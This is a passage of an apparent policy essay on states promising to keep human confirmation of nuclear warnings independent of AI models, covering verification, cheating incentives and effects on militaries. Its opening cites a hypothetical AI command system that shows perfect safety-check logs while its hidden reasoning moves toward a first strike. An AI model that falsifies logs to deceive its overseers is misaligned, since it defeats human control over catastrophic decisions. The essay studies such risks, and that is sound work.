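The AI system should not produce those records itself. Fujimoto and Benz describe a hypothetical nuclear command system that displays perfect logs of every safety check while its actual reasoning moves towards a first strike. They are right that nobody can yet verify how an advanced model will decide. The promise partly avoids this problem because B needs to know only that people reach their own conclusion without A's model, and doesn't need to understand the model.

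The promise would be useful even with such weak verification, mainly because a state that broke it would also endanger itself. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement needs less monitoring when states are less tempted to cheat. Fujimoto and Benz add that each state has reason to want its enemies to keep human control, even if it doesn't trust the people in control.

A state might still be tempted to automate its response to make its threats more convincing. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, suggests that the strategic and moral costs may discourage this. Cheating in secret would not help, because automation makes a threat more convincing only if the enemy knows about it. A government is more likely to cheat secretly for speed, because it could gain those ten minutes without telling anyone.

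The promise could also influence A's own armed forces. Engineers would have to design the warning centre so that a second team could work without the software. Commanders would have to keep training people to read the raw data. An officer who saw colleagues skipping the check could cite the public commitment when objecting, though this would help less in a state that punishes officers for speaking up.

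In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. They consider such treaties fragile because nothing in them slows a collapse once trust is gone. That warning applies less to a promise that mostly protects a state from its own mistakes than to one that stops it from doing something it wants to do.

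B should not relax its other precautions because of the promise, for example by keeping fewer of its missiles on submarines. If B changed nothing else and A cheated, B would be in roughly the same danger as before and would have given up only some decision time. The two states could also agree on what to do when there is no time for confirmation. If they agreed that an unconfirmed AI warning never justifies a launch, an officer with three minutes left would at least know the rule.
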